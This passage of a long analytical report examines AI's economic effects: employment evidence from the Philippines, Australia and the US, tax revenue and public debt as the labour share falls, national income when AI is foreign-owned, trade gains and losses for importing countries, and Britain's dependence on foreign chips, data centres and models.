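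Growth in the Philippines doesn't rule out displacement either. Punongbayan notes that firms can cut some positions while adding others, and that they might have hired more people without AI. The wider Philippine outsourcing industry has lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. But Punongbayan thinks the lower target partly corrects an ambitious forecast, because reaching the old one would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year and the industry grew by only 3.7 percent in 2025. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also reduce hiring, even if AI had no effect.

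Revelio Labs also tracked where call-centre workers in middle-income countries go when they change jobs. About 11 percent move into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Some of these people left by choice, so the figures don't measure displacement, but they show how workers can lose income without adding to unemployment.

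### What national employment data showed by late 2026

Open Forum's *Risks and opportunities* quotes results from Australia's employment department, which compared occupations by their exposure to automation. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5 percent in the least exposed fifth. The most exposed fifth would have had 3.7 percent more jobs by the end of that period if it had grown as fast as the least exposed fifth. AI may not be the reason for the gap, since demand for manual and personal services may have grown faster anyway.

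The department also compared employment in each occupation with its trend before ChatGPT, which accounts for differences that already existed. Employment was about 2 percent below trend in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average (typically more exposed than about five in six others). An occupation that grew unusually fast during the pandemic could also fall below trend, even if AI had no effect on it. The department found no evidence of broad upheaval and called AI's effect on employment highly uncertain.

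American data look worse. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated in November 2026 that the country was missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs. It had 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 growth path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are ones that employers would have created since then if the earlier trend had continued. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

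The estimated shortfall depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment had been expected to grow 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019, the estimate would fall by about 700,000 jobs. The researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may have contributed. The timing supports these explanations, because the fall began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms can have used AI enough to need fewer staff.

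By 2026, however, AI may have been doing the work of roughly a million people in a country with about 160 million workers. This assumes that it did 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks, as Korinek and colleagues estimate, and at least half of that without a worker. AI could explain a large part of the shortfall, but only if most of that work was in these occupations and their employers found little else for people to do.

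Studies of the whole US workforce have found less evidence of an effect. Yale's Budget Lab reported in June 2026 that it saw no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared occupations where people use Claude heavily with those where they use it less, before and after 2023. Across 321 occupations, it detected no effect on employment but found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth where use was high. The decline was largest among low earners, and top earners showed no significant effect. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises during the labour shortages that followed the pandemic, so their slower wage growth afterwards may have had little to do with AI.

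The clearest signs of an effect are in the hiring of young people. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. An August 2026 Stanford study, which Punongbayan cites, used US payroll records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with workers the same age in less exposed ones. It found that employment in the exposed group lagged behind, largely because of weaker hiring.

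An earlier study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford put the relative decline for this age group at about 13 percent in the most exposed occupations, after adjusting for conditions at each firm. That adjustment weakens the case for interest rates as the main cause, since higher borrowing costs affect a whole firm. Interest rates could still be the main cause, however, because a firm short of money may cancel software projects before it cuts anything else. The August study describes its results as early indicators, not estimates of cause and effect.

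Weak entry-level hiring would matter even if total employment did not fall. New recruits learn by doing simple tasks, and if AI takes those over, firms could later run short of experienced staff. The Straits Times column recommends paid apprenticeships and supervised moves into harder work. Employers would pay for this training years before they need the skills.

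## Tax revenue and public debt

When a firm uses AI instead of filling fifty posts, the government loses the income and payroll tax on fifty salaries. The money that would have paid those salaries goes to the firm's owners, to its customers through lower prices, or to the company that supplies the AI. Many governments tax owners' income less heavily than wages, so a country can become richer while its tax revenue fails to keep up.

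### The arithmetic of a falling labour share

revenue = GDP × (labour share × tax rate on labour income + capital share × tax rate on capital income)

The rates here are effective rates, the tax actually paid as a percentage of income. Suppose a country has a GDP of 100 and a labour share of 60 percent, and it collects 25 percent of labour income and 15 percent of capital income. Its revenue is 15 from labour and 6 from capital, or 21 in total. AI then raises GDP to 120.

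| Labour share after AI | Revenue | Revenue as a share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 25.2 | 21% |
| 50% | 24.0 | 20% |
| 40% | 22.8 | 19% |
| 25% | 21.0 | 17.5% |
| 20% | 20.4 | 17% |

Revenue as a share of GDP falls as soon as the labour share drops below 60 percent. Revenue in money stays above the original 21 until wages have shrunk so much that the labour share reaches 25 percent, because at these rates the tax on 1.67 of extra profit makes up for the tax on 1 of lost wages. At the GDP and labour share in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, these rates would raise 23 percent more revenue from an economy 32 percent larger.

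The shortfall matters if spending grows with the economy. A government that started with a balanced budget and kept spending 21 percent of GDP would run a deficit of 1 percent of GDP once the labour share fell to 50 percent.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, considers such worries overstated. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), ITIF estimates that the US labour share would have to fall from 57 percent to about 52 percent in a single year, or to about 21 percent after ten years, before revenue dropped below its starting level. But ITIF assumes that revenue grows by about 4 percent a year, including inflation. With real growth of 2 percent, the ten-year threshold would be about 39 percent. ITIF also leaves out tax on the income that moves to capital, which makes its threshold too high. If the government collected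 10 percent of that income, the threshold would fall to about 13 percent. ITIF is therefore right that revenue would fall outright only after an extreme change. But a government can have budget problems long before its revenue falls, because its spending grows too.

### Why capital income bears less tax in the United States

The top federal tax rate on wages is 37 percent, the corporate tax rate is 21 percent and the top rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8 percent, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*. A shareholder subject to both the corporate tax and the top capital gains rate would pay about 40 percent of their share of a company's profit in tax, so these rates alone don't favour capital.

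Most owners pay much less because they can delay or avoid the second tax. They owe no tax on a share's rise in value until they sell the share, and if they die first, their heirs never pay tax on that rise. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments also hold a lot of capital on favourable tax terms.

Dynan and colleagues estimated the effective rate on the capital income that AI would generate. They began with Congressional Budget Office figures for new investments that earn just enough to be worth making, which bear a tax of about 6 percent on equipment and 21 percent on buildings, or roughly 10 percent on average. Existing assets and unusually high profits bear more. After a 21 percent corporate tax and an effective capital gains tax of 9 percent, the total is 28 percent:

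1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 0.28

The estimate assumes that AI's capital income would be split evenly between the two kinds, which gives a tax rate of 19 percent, and lowers this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. The richest fifth of households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent on all their income.

The half-and-half split is a guess, and the tax rate depends heavily on it. If most of AI's profits came from a few companies with little competition, the rate before evasion would be close to 28 percent, and the shift from labour to capital would cost the government little or no revenue. If most of the income came from ordinary returns on servers, which are equipment, the rate could be below 10 percent.

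### Lost wages and the price of AI

Competition between AI suppliers is also central to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. Price and Suresh sort possible outcomes by whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether suppliers charge monopoly prices or sell AI at cost. They simulate a case in which AI displaces a tenth of the workforce and a hypothetical one in which it displaces all workers.

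The earlier example shows why both questions matter. Suppose AI takes over jobs in that country that pay 6 in total, and it costs almost nothing to run. Nothing else changes. The table gives the resulting GDP and revenue in money terms, which started at 100 and 21.

| | Workers find jobs at the same pay | Workers find no jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers keep the saving as profit | GDP 106, revenue 21.9 | GDP 100, revenue 20.4 |
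| Customers receive the saving through lower prices | GDP 100, revenue 21.0 | GDP 94, revenue 19.5 |

In the case with no new jobs and low prices, the country produces as much as before, but prices are 6 percent lower. Revenue of 19.5 buys almost as much as 20.7 did, so public services need not get much worse. But the government's debt doesn't shrink with prices, so a debt of 100 would rise from 100 to 106 percent of GDP without new borrowing. Price and Suresh therefore recommend that policymakers support total spending in the economy if AI causes prices to fall, but cautiously, because this could add to the debt.

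Price and Suresh find that higher corporate profits would not make up for the lost taxes on labour unless Congress raised the corporate tax rate considerably. The rate would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. They expect a shock to the budget equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers found similar pay elsewhere.

Their summary says that 84 percent of federal revenue comes from individual and payroll taxes, and describes both as taxes on labour income. This overstates the revenue at risk, because individual income tax also covers dividends and capital gains. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), a later RAND brief, puts labour's share at about two thirds. The brief estimates that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work. Lawyers, software developers and financial professionals would lose the most,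 and because these jobs are well paid, the government would lose more tax per job than if AI replaced low-paid workers.

The Budget Lab at Yale assumes faster growth and finds a more favourable result. Axios reports that in the lab's rapid-growth case, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year, the labour share falls and federal revenue is $216 billion higher in 2030, about a tenth of the deficit the CBO expects for that year. In the slow-growth case, revenue hardly changes. Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America’s debt?* adds that the gain from rapid growth would be roughly half as large if income shifted to capital. If the $216 billion already reflects that shift, the same growth with a steady labour share would raise revenue by about $430 billion.

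The RAND and Yale results differ in direction largely because Price and Suresh examine what the government loses when AI takes over existing work, while the Yale economists include the tax on additional output. In the example above, revenue rises only when displaced workers produce something else and suppliers keep the saving as taxable profit.

### From revenue to debt

Debt also depends on spending and interest. Dynan and colleagues start with the CBO's projection that federal debt will grow from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They then add faster TFP growth in nonfarm businesses, beyond the small gain from AI that the CBO already includes.

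| | Extra TFP growth, points a year | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056, percent of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBO projection | 0 | | 175 |
| Shared gains | 0.5 | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| Higher inequality | 0.5 | Richest fifth, through wages and capital | 126 |
| Job losses, with new jobs | 0.5 | Richest fifth, through wages and capital | 126 |
| Permanent job losses | 1.0 | Richest fifth, through capital only | 126 |

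Debt is lower when only the richest fifth of households gain, because their average tax rate is higher than the 20.6 percent average for all households.

The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* wrongly concludes from these results that debt falls most when income shifts from labour to capital. The shift itself raises debt. The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the others, but light taxation of capital cancels the benefit. If the richest fifth received the same additional income partly as wages, debt would fall to about 81 percent of GDP, so the lower tax rate on capital adds 45 percentage points to the debt over thirty years.

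In the shared-gains scenario, the debt-to-GDP ratio is 39 percentage points lower than in the CBO's projection. Slower growth in spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 of those points, and the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt accounts for 7. Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2, because GDP grows almost as fast as tax revenue.

The spending effect comes partly from the law and partly from the CBO's methods. American pensions rise with wages until a person retires and with prices afterwards, so faster growth leaves existing pensioners further behind workers. Dynan and colleagues also follow the CBO in assuming that, for ten years, Congress won't raise discretionary spending in response to faster growth. This spending, which Congress sets each year, includes defence, research and transport. In their projection, it shrinks from 6.1 to 4.5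 percent of GDP between 2025 and 2056.

They doubt this will happen. Defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and other discretionary spending has shown none for six. If Congress let all non-interest spending keep pace with GDP, the 39-point improvement would shrink to roughly 9, so most of the projected gain depends on Congress letting spending fall as a share of GDP.

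At the Brookings Institution, Harris and colleagues cover only ten years but assume a larger shock. They estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut about 5 percentage points of GDP from the annual deficit by 2036. In their summary, they also describe the deficit falling from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. That is a fall of only about 4 points, presumably because the deficit would otherwise have grown by 2036. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the reduction at $2.2 trillion, which appears to be the saving in 2036 alone, since 5 percent of that year's GDP would be about that much.

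Five side effects could cancel more than half of this gain. Bove reports the paper's estimates for four of them:

- Better medicine adds 3 million people of retirement age by 2036.
- About 6 million fewer people work.
- Interest costs rise by about $60 billion by 2036.
- An AI arms race adds more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.

The fifth is the shift of income from labour to capital. A rough calculation suggests that this shift and the loss of work account for most of the $1.1 trillion or more that the side effects would take away. Longer lives would add $126 billion in costs if each additional pensioner cost $42,000 a year, and defence would add about $35 billion in an average year. Together with the $60 billion in interest, these come to about $220 billion, a fifth of the total.

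Harris and colleagues find that the assumed rate of GDP growth affects the deficit far more than anything else in their model. A government that wants to predict AI's effect on its budget more accurately would therefore learn most from a better estimate of GDP growth.

### Interest rates, longer lives and support for workers

Faster growth usually raises interest rates because firms want to borrow more to invest. The effect on debt follows from a simple relation:

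debt ratio next year = debt ratio this year × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + GDP growth) + deficit before interest

The debt ratio and the deficit are shares of GDP, and growth includes inflation. If AI raises both the interest rate and growth by half a percentage point, the first term hardly changes. The government still gains for some years, because it pays the old rate on existing debt until that debt falls due.

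Dynan and colleagues follow the CBO in assuming that interest rates rise by about as much as TFP growth. If rates didn't rise at all, debt in their shared-gains scenario would be another 12 percentage points of GDP lower after thirty years. They say rates could rise less than assumed if AI attracted foreign lenders, or more if it required enough investment in computers and power stations.

The United States already spends $88 billion a month on interest, or nearly $1.1 trillion a year, according to Fortune (2026). The extra $60 billion in the Brookings paper would add less than 6 percent to that. The increase may be small partly because smaller deficits would reduce how much the government had to borrow.

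Harris and colleagues include the cost of longer lives, while Dynan and colleagues don't model a change in life expectancy. Dynan and colleagues' spending projection depends on how pensions and health programmes respond to economic growth. Combining the two assessments would make the thirty-year outlook worse, because people whose lives AI extended in the 2030s could draw benefits into the 2050s.

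The effect of AI on public debt depends partly on how much support a government chooses to give displaced workers. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports on a model from Yale's Budget Lab, which assumed productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade. If everyone who wanted work still had it, US federal debt would be 100.3 percent of GDP in 2035, against 118 percent without the surge. If many people left the labour force and received $5,500 a year each, about the value of current unemployment benefits, debt would reach 108 percent. With $42,000 each, the average value of retirement benefits, it would reach 112 percent, and two thirds of the improvement would be lost.

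Dynan and colleagues estimate the same public debt with and without temporary job losses because they assume that the people still employed make up the lost output, perhaps by working longer hours. They also leave out any extra benefits for those who lose their jobs. Their result therefore doesn't show that job losses would add nothing to the debt. They calculate separately that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest.

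AI might also reduce the cost of government. Gaudette and Moller suggest it could detect fraud before the government pays out money and help the tax authority choose whom to audit. Better enforcement would be most useful if income shifted from labor to capital, since Dynan and colleagues attribute 4 percentage points of the gap between labor and capital tax rates to evasion.

### Countries with other tax systems

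A falling labour share reduces the tax raised from a given national income wherever labour is taxed more heavily than capital. Many countries, though, raise a large part of their revenue from value-added tax (VAT), which buyers pay on most purchases. The US federal government has no VAT.

Revenue from a tax on spending depends less on who earns the income, but it still falls as a share of GDP when income shifts from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more. In the earlier example, GDP rises from 100 to 120 and the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent. If workers spend 90 percent of their income and owners 70 percent, revenue from a 20 percent tax on all spending would fall from 16.4 to 16 percent of GDP. Income tax revenue in the same example falls from 21 to 20 percent of GDP, a proportional drop about twice as large. VAT offers less protection if AI makes services very cheap,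 because the government collects a percentage of a smaller bill.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that the maximum revenue from taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. They expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue before that point. They also distinguish the return needed to make an investment worthwhile from any profit above it. Taxing the necessary return discourages investment, which is ITIF's main objection to higher taxes on capital. The objection has less force against a tax on monopoly profits from AI, because taxing profit above the necessary return does not discourage investment. However, that profit is hard to separate from the necessary return in a company's accounts.

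The American spending results apply less well to Britain, where the state pension rises each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5 percent, even for people who have already retired. If AI raised British wages, pensions would rise with them, and the government would not get the saving that Dynan and colleagues project for the United States. Across the OECD, an AI productivity boost could at best lower debt in 2036 from about 150 to 140 percent of GDP, according to estimates in Modern Diplomacy's *AI Boom Could Ease Debt Pressures, But Won't Solve Fiscal Crises* (2026).

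All four American assessments concern the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based and many of their shareholders live. The US Treasury can tax the companies' profits and, eventually, the shareholders' gains. Bove notes that capital gains taxes contributed more than any other source to the rise in federal revenue during the internet boom of the 1990s. A country whose residents own few AI shares would miss most of such a windfall. Even the United States could lose some of the corporate tax, because companies can move their intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. Price and Suresh want Congress to stop this practice.

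A country that imports its AI may collect no tax on some of the new profits. In the first example, if 12 of the 60 in capital income went untaxed to a foreign developer, revenue would fall from 24 to 22.2. The government could tax the use of AI at home instead, but local firms would then pay more for it than their foreign competitors. An investment boom elsewhere might also raise the interest rate the government pays. With debt equal to GDP, a half-point rise in interest rates without faster growth would eventually add about half a percent of GDP to the debt each year.

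## Domestic output and national income when the AI is owned abroad

Gross national income (GNI) adjusts GDP for income that crosses the border, to show what a country's residents earn:

GNI = GDP + income residents receive from abroad − income paid to foreigners

A fee for using an American model counts as an import, which GDP already excludes, and not as income, which here means wages, interest and profits. GDP and GNI differ when foreigners own something inside the country, such as a data centre or a local sales company.

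### One task at two prices

In this example, a firm sells a service for 120, pays a worker 100 to do the main task, and keeps 20 as profit. The firm then replaces the worker with a foreign-owned AI model, for a fee of either 20 or 80, and still charges 120. The worker either finds another job that produces output worth 100 and pays 100, or finds none. As in the earlier budget example, wages are taxed at 25 percent and profit at 15 percent.

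| | GDP | Wages | Profit | Imports | Tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 28 |
| Fee of 20, new job | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Fee of 20, no job | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Fee of 80, new job | 140 | 100 | 40 | 80 | 31 |
| Fee of 80, no job | 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 6 |

At either price, the country gains if the worker finds an equally good job and loses if the worker finds none. The firm gains in all four cases. It would pay any fee below 100, so its decision to buy the AI doesn't show that the country benefits.

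GNI equals GDP in every row. If the developer instead charges the fee of 80 through a local subsidiary that has almost no costs, and the worker has a new job, the 80 counts as domestic output and GDP is 220, compared with 140 when the firm imported the service. The subsidiary pays 12 in tax and sends 68 to its foreign owner, so GNI is 152 and residents are only 12 better off.

Real GDP can also fail to show the loss from a price rise. Statisticians calculate it at constant prices, so if the fee rose from 20 to 80 and the firm used the model as much as before, real GDP would not change, even though residents would be 60 poorer.

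### Ireland's national accounts

Ireland is the standard example of GDP diverging from national income. In 2015 several multinationals moved intellectual property there, and the Central Statistics Office reported that GDP had grown by 26 percent in one year. Most of the new output was profit that belonged to foreign shareholders.

Even GNI overstated what residents earned. Patents and software lose value each year, and their owners set aside part of the revenue to cover the loss. That part doesn't leave the country as profit, so it stays in GNI although no resident receives it. The statistics office now publishes a modified GNI that removes this depreciation and some similar items. In 2023 modified GNI was about €290 billion, while GDP was about €510 billion.

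Foreign-owned data centres would distort the figures in the same way, because AI chips lose value quickly. If half of the A$32 billion Anthropic plans to spend in Queensland went on foreign-owned chips that last five years, their depreciation would add A$3.2 billion a year to Australia's GDP and GNI, even though that money would only repay the owners for worn-out chips.

Ireland still gained because it taxes the profits, and corporation tax provides more than a quarter of its tax revenue. The countries where the customers live have less to tax. Wossnig (2026) notes in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that a British customer of OpenAI contracts with the company's Irish entity or its American parent, so the payment goes abroad and counts as an import.

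### What sets the fee

A firm won't pay more for AI than the 100 its worker costs, and a developer can't keep charging less than its model costs to run. If two developers have models that can do the task, and each model costs 15 to run, competition will push the fee towards 15. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the same effect. Wossnig reports that Chinese open-weight models led the download charts by early 2026. But open-weight models only hold down the price of tasks they can do, so a developer with the only model good enough for a task can charge almost 100.

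Scarce chips can keep the fee high even when the model is free. If a shortage raises the cost of computing from 15 to 70, users pay at least 70 whichever model they run. The money then goes to the owners of the chips, who may also be foreign.

Residents get some of the fee back if they own shares in the supplier. If the supplier charges 80 and spends 20, it earns a profit of 60, and residents who own 5 percent of its shares have a claim to 3 of that. For small shareholdings, GNI includes only the dividends, so it misses the gain if the company reinvests its profit and the share price rises. Foreign shares also carry risk. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), head of the International Monetary Fund, warns that sizable cross-border holdings of AI assets could spread the losses from a crash around the world.

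Wossnig simulates how much income could leave a country like Britain. In the simulation, AI eventually does nearly all cognitive work, and foreign suppliers keep a quarter of the value added in that work as a licence fee above their costs. About 13 percent of national output then goes abroad. The quarter is an assumption, loosely based on the markups of large American firms. The outflow would be much smaller with less automation. In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, AI takes over tasks that paid about 5.4 percent of GDP. If foreign suppliers kept a quarter of that, about 1.4 percent of GDP would go abroad, offsetting nearly half of the scenario's 3 percent productivity gain.

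The effect on Britain also depends on how the suppliers use the money. If they invest all of it in British assets, they end up owning about 70 percent of the country's capital. If they take it home as goods, they own none, but Britain invests less and its output is roughly a quarter lower than in the first case.

Ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing from the AI licence fee, because British firms deduct it as a cost. A 10 percent levy on AI revenue earned in Britain raises 3.7 percent of output, wherever the servers are. Suppliers could reduce what they owe by booking sales in a low-tax country. Competition from open-weight models would also keep income in Britain, but it would leave no excess profit to tax.

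Measured inequality can be lower in a country that imports its AI, because the people who collect the profits live elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues find the same effect in their model and point out that it comes with lower total income.

### Why data-centre spending adds less to GDP than it costs

When a country buys a foreign server for 100, its investment and imports each rise by 100. GDP includes investment and subtracts imports, so the purchase itself doesn't change GDP.

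The United States shows how much this matters. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumes that imports make up 75 percent of this extra spending, with a share of about 90 percent for computers and 10 percent for construction. The direct addition to GDP is therefore small:

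1.3 × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3 percent

Furman then ran the extra spending through the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, which includes indirect effects that raise or lower output, such as higher interest rates that discourage house building. In the simulation, GDP was again about 0.3 percent higher than without the boom, and unemployment was 0.1 percentage points lower. Adding the rise in AI share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend, increased the GDP effect to 0.6 percent.

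These figures leave out any productivity gain from AI. In *What If?*, which presents the underlying simulations, Furman also cautions that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses. But based on the trade data, the import share could be above 75 percent, which would make the effect even smaller.

Some American spending on imports raises output in other countries. Georgieva names the Asian countries that supply the hardware as beneficiaries, and the World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) dates the surge in American hardware imports to late 2023. A country that hosts data centres without making the equipment gains little while they are being built. If three quarters of the spending on the Queensland project went to imports and construction took four years, the project would directly add about A$2 billion a year to Australia's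 GDP, or less than 0.1 percent.

### The case that importers gain

The users of a new technology usually receive most of its benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since the late 1940s, because competitors copied them and prices fell. If the same happens with AI, importing countries will get cheap models without having paid for failed research or surplus data centres. The precedent is weaker if a few companies control the best models and the chips.

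*AI meets trade*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person, depending on the country. Countries that adopt AI slowly still benefit from cheaper imports that others produce with it, but they have to use AI themselves to stay competitive in the most exposed industries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* similarly argues that developing countries don't need to build the largest models, but must adapt AI to their own languages and institutions.

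IMF researchers have estimated the gains by region. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, start with a productivity gain in a benchmark country and scale it:

region's gain = benchmark gain × (region's exposure × preparedness) ÷ (benchmark's exposure × preparedness) × access

Exposure is the share of workers in highly exposed occupations. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 for every region in the main results. In sectors that trade little across borders, such as education and construction, low-income countries have an exposure of 0.47 and a preparedness of 0.35, while the United States has 0.67 and 0.77:

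(0.47 × 0.35) ÷ (0.67 × 0.77) = 0.32

Their productivity gain in these sectors is about a third of the American gain. Halving their access to AI would reduce it to a sixth of the American gain.

With high productivity growth, GDP after ten years is 5.6 percent higher in the United States and nearly 4 percent higher worldwide. With low productivity growth, the figures are 1.9 and 1.3 percent. Rich countries' currencies may also weaken, which would make their exports cheaper for other countries. The Asset reports separate estimates in which AI raises GDP after a decade by over 2 percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. That difference would be less than 1 point if emerging economies halved their preparedness gap with the United States.

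The IMF results don't show that importers would keep their gains. Cerutti and colleagues treat AI as a rise in each region's own productivity, so nobody in their model pays a foreign developer for it. The model also has no foreign ownership and sets markups on imports at 5 percent or less, so it omits most of the ways AI profits could leave a country.

### The case that importers lose

A country can lose more on what it sells than it saves on what it buys. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model a poor country that has only labour. It exports simple goods such as textiles to rich countries, which combine them with capital:

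world output = K^α × L^(1−α)

The poor country's income per worker is (1 − α) × (K/L)^α, where K is the world's capital, including skills, L is the world's unskilled labour, and α is capital's share of income. AI that replaces labour raises α. The table shows what happens if α rises from 0.4 to 0.5, with capital per worker shown as a multiple of the level at which firms start to use the new technology.

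| Capital per worker | Change in world output | Change in the poor country's income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | +7% | −11% |
| 10 | +26% | +5% |

When capital is plentiful, the extra output outweighs the fall in labour's share. When it is scarce, the poor country becomes poorer even though the world as a whole becomes richer. Over time investors add capital, and in this simple version workers end up better off. But if land or minerals are also scarce, their owners can take the gains, and workers can lose permanently.

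A government can tax the winners within its own borders to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that no institution can do this between countries, and that AI tends to create dominant firms in a few powerful countries.

Their example is manufacturing, but AI now competes most directly with exported office work. The Asset cites early evidence that AI is hurting call centres and outsourcing in India and the Philippines, although other causes are hard to rule out, as the employment figures showed. Some countries also depend on wages earned abroad. Murugan and colleagues report that remittances equal about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and that more than 80 percent of the money comes from the United States. GNI leaves out most of this income, because statisticians treat money from emigrants as a gift. A fall in remittances could therefore impoverish households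 without lowering GDP or GNI much.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Both arguments can be right, for different countries. A rough calculation includes four quantities:

change in national income = output of displaced workers in new jobs − fees paid abroad + income from foreign AI shares − lost export earnings

Suppose that in two countries AI takes over domestic tasks that paid workers 5 percent of GDP, and the displaced workers go on to produce four fifths as much as before. Residents of neither country own shares in foreign AI companies. The first country has no exports that compete with AI. The second exports office services worth 8 percent of GDP and has to cut their price by 30 percent. The table gives the change in each country's national income as a percentage of GDP.

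| | Fees are 20% of the old wages | Fees are 80% of the old wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No exposed exports | +3.0 | 0 |
| Exposed exports | +0.6 | −2.4 |

The most useful evidence would compare what a country pays foreign suppliers for AI with what AI saves it. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, provide part of this evidence by using records of Claude use to estimate the labour cost that AI saves in different countries. They find that in developing economies a small group of professionals generates virtually all the value of AI use. Payments are harder to trace because suppliers choose where to book their sales. Researchers would also need the cost of a finished task rather than the price per word of AI output, since users switch to newer models and give them longer tasks.

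For exporters, the best evidence would be the prices and volumes of outsourced services and what displaced workers earn in their next jobs. Competition from open-weight models currently favours importers, while countries that sell office work have the most to lose. But current AI fees may not last, because the leading developers' investors are paying part of the cost of the AI that other countries import. According to Wossnig, OpenAI reportedly spends well over a dollar for every dollar of revenue, and the leading developers don't expect to be consistently profitable until about 2029 or 2030.

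## Dependence on foreign chips, data centres and models

Foreign suppliers of AI can raise their fees, and they or their governments can cut a country off. Dependence is how much foreign supply a country uses, and vulnerability is the harm it would suffer if that supply stopped. A country that buys all its AI abroad, but from several developers in different places, is very dependent but may lose little when one of them withdraws. A country that uses little foreign AI may still be vulnerable if, for example, its hospitals read scans with one foreign model that nothing else can replace.

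AI sovereignty is a country's ability to make and carry out its own decisions about the AI it relies on. It is a matter of degree and doesn't require self-sufficiency. In a House of Commons debate in March, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), one British MP suggested a stricter test, under which sovereign technology is something "a foreign power could not switch off". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited a looser definition based on an organisation's capacity to make informed choices. The stricter test suits a hospital or a payment system, but even the United States would fail it if it were applied to a whole economy, because US AI companies need chips from Taiwan.

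### The layers of supply

AI services rest on several layers of supply. How soon a stoppage would hurt depends on the layer. The table describes Britain's position.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Effect if supply stops | When it hurts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Nvidia (US) designs most of them, TSMC (Taiwan) makes them on Dutch machines | No new chips, but installed ones keep working | After months or years |
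| Data centres | American cloud companies, some British operators | Less capacity, or none at the sites affected | After days or months |
| Control software | American cloud companies | Working machines refuse jobs | At once |
| Models | American and Chinese developers | Users lose models they reach online but keep those they have downloaded | At once |
| Energy | The British grid, partly on imported gas | Data centres shut down or run less | After hours or months |

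According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Biden-era US rule put country-specific caps on chip exports, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. A country would have some time to respond to such a cap because its installed chips would keep working, but it would have no time if it lost a model or the software that runs its machines.

Energy mostly limits how much a country can build at home. Britain's technology department, DSIT (2025), puts the country's power costs in 2023 at about four times the American level. The difference in cost for a whole data centre is smaller, because electricity is only part of the total. The department's figures imply that operating a 1-gigawatt site costs about £9.5 billion in London and £8.4 billion in northern Virginia, a difference of 13 percent. Slow planning decisions and grid connections may deter builders as much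 as the price of power.

### British servers under foreign control

Britain hosts around 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent of the world total, according to research described in Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

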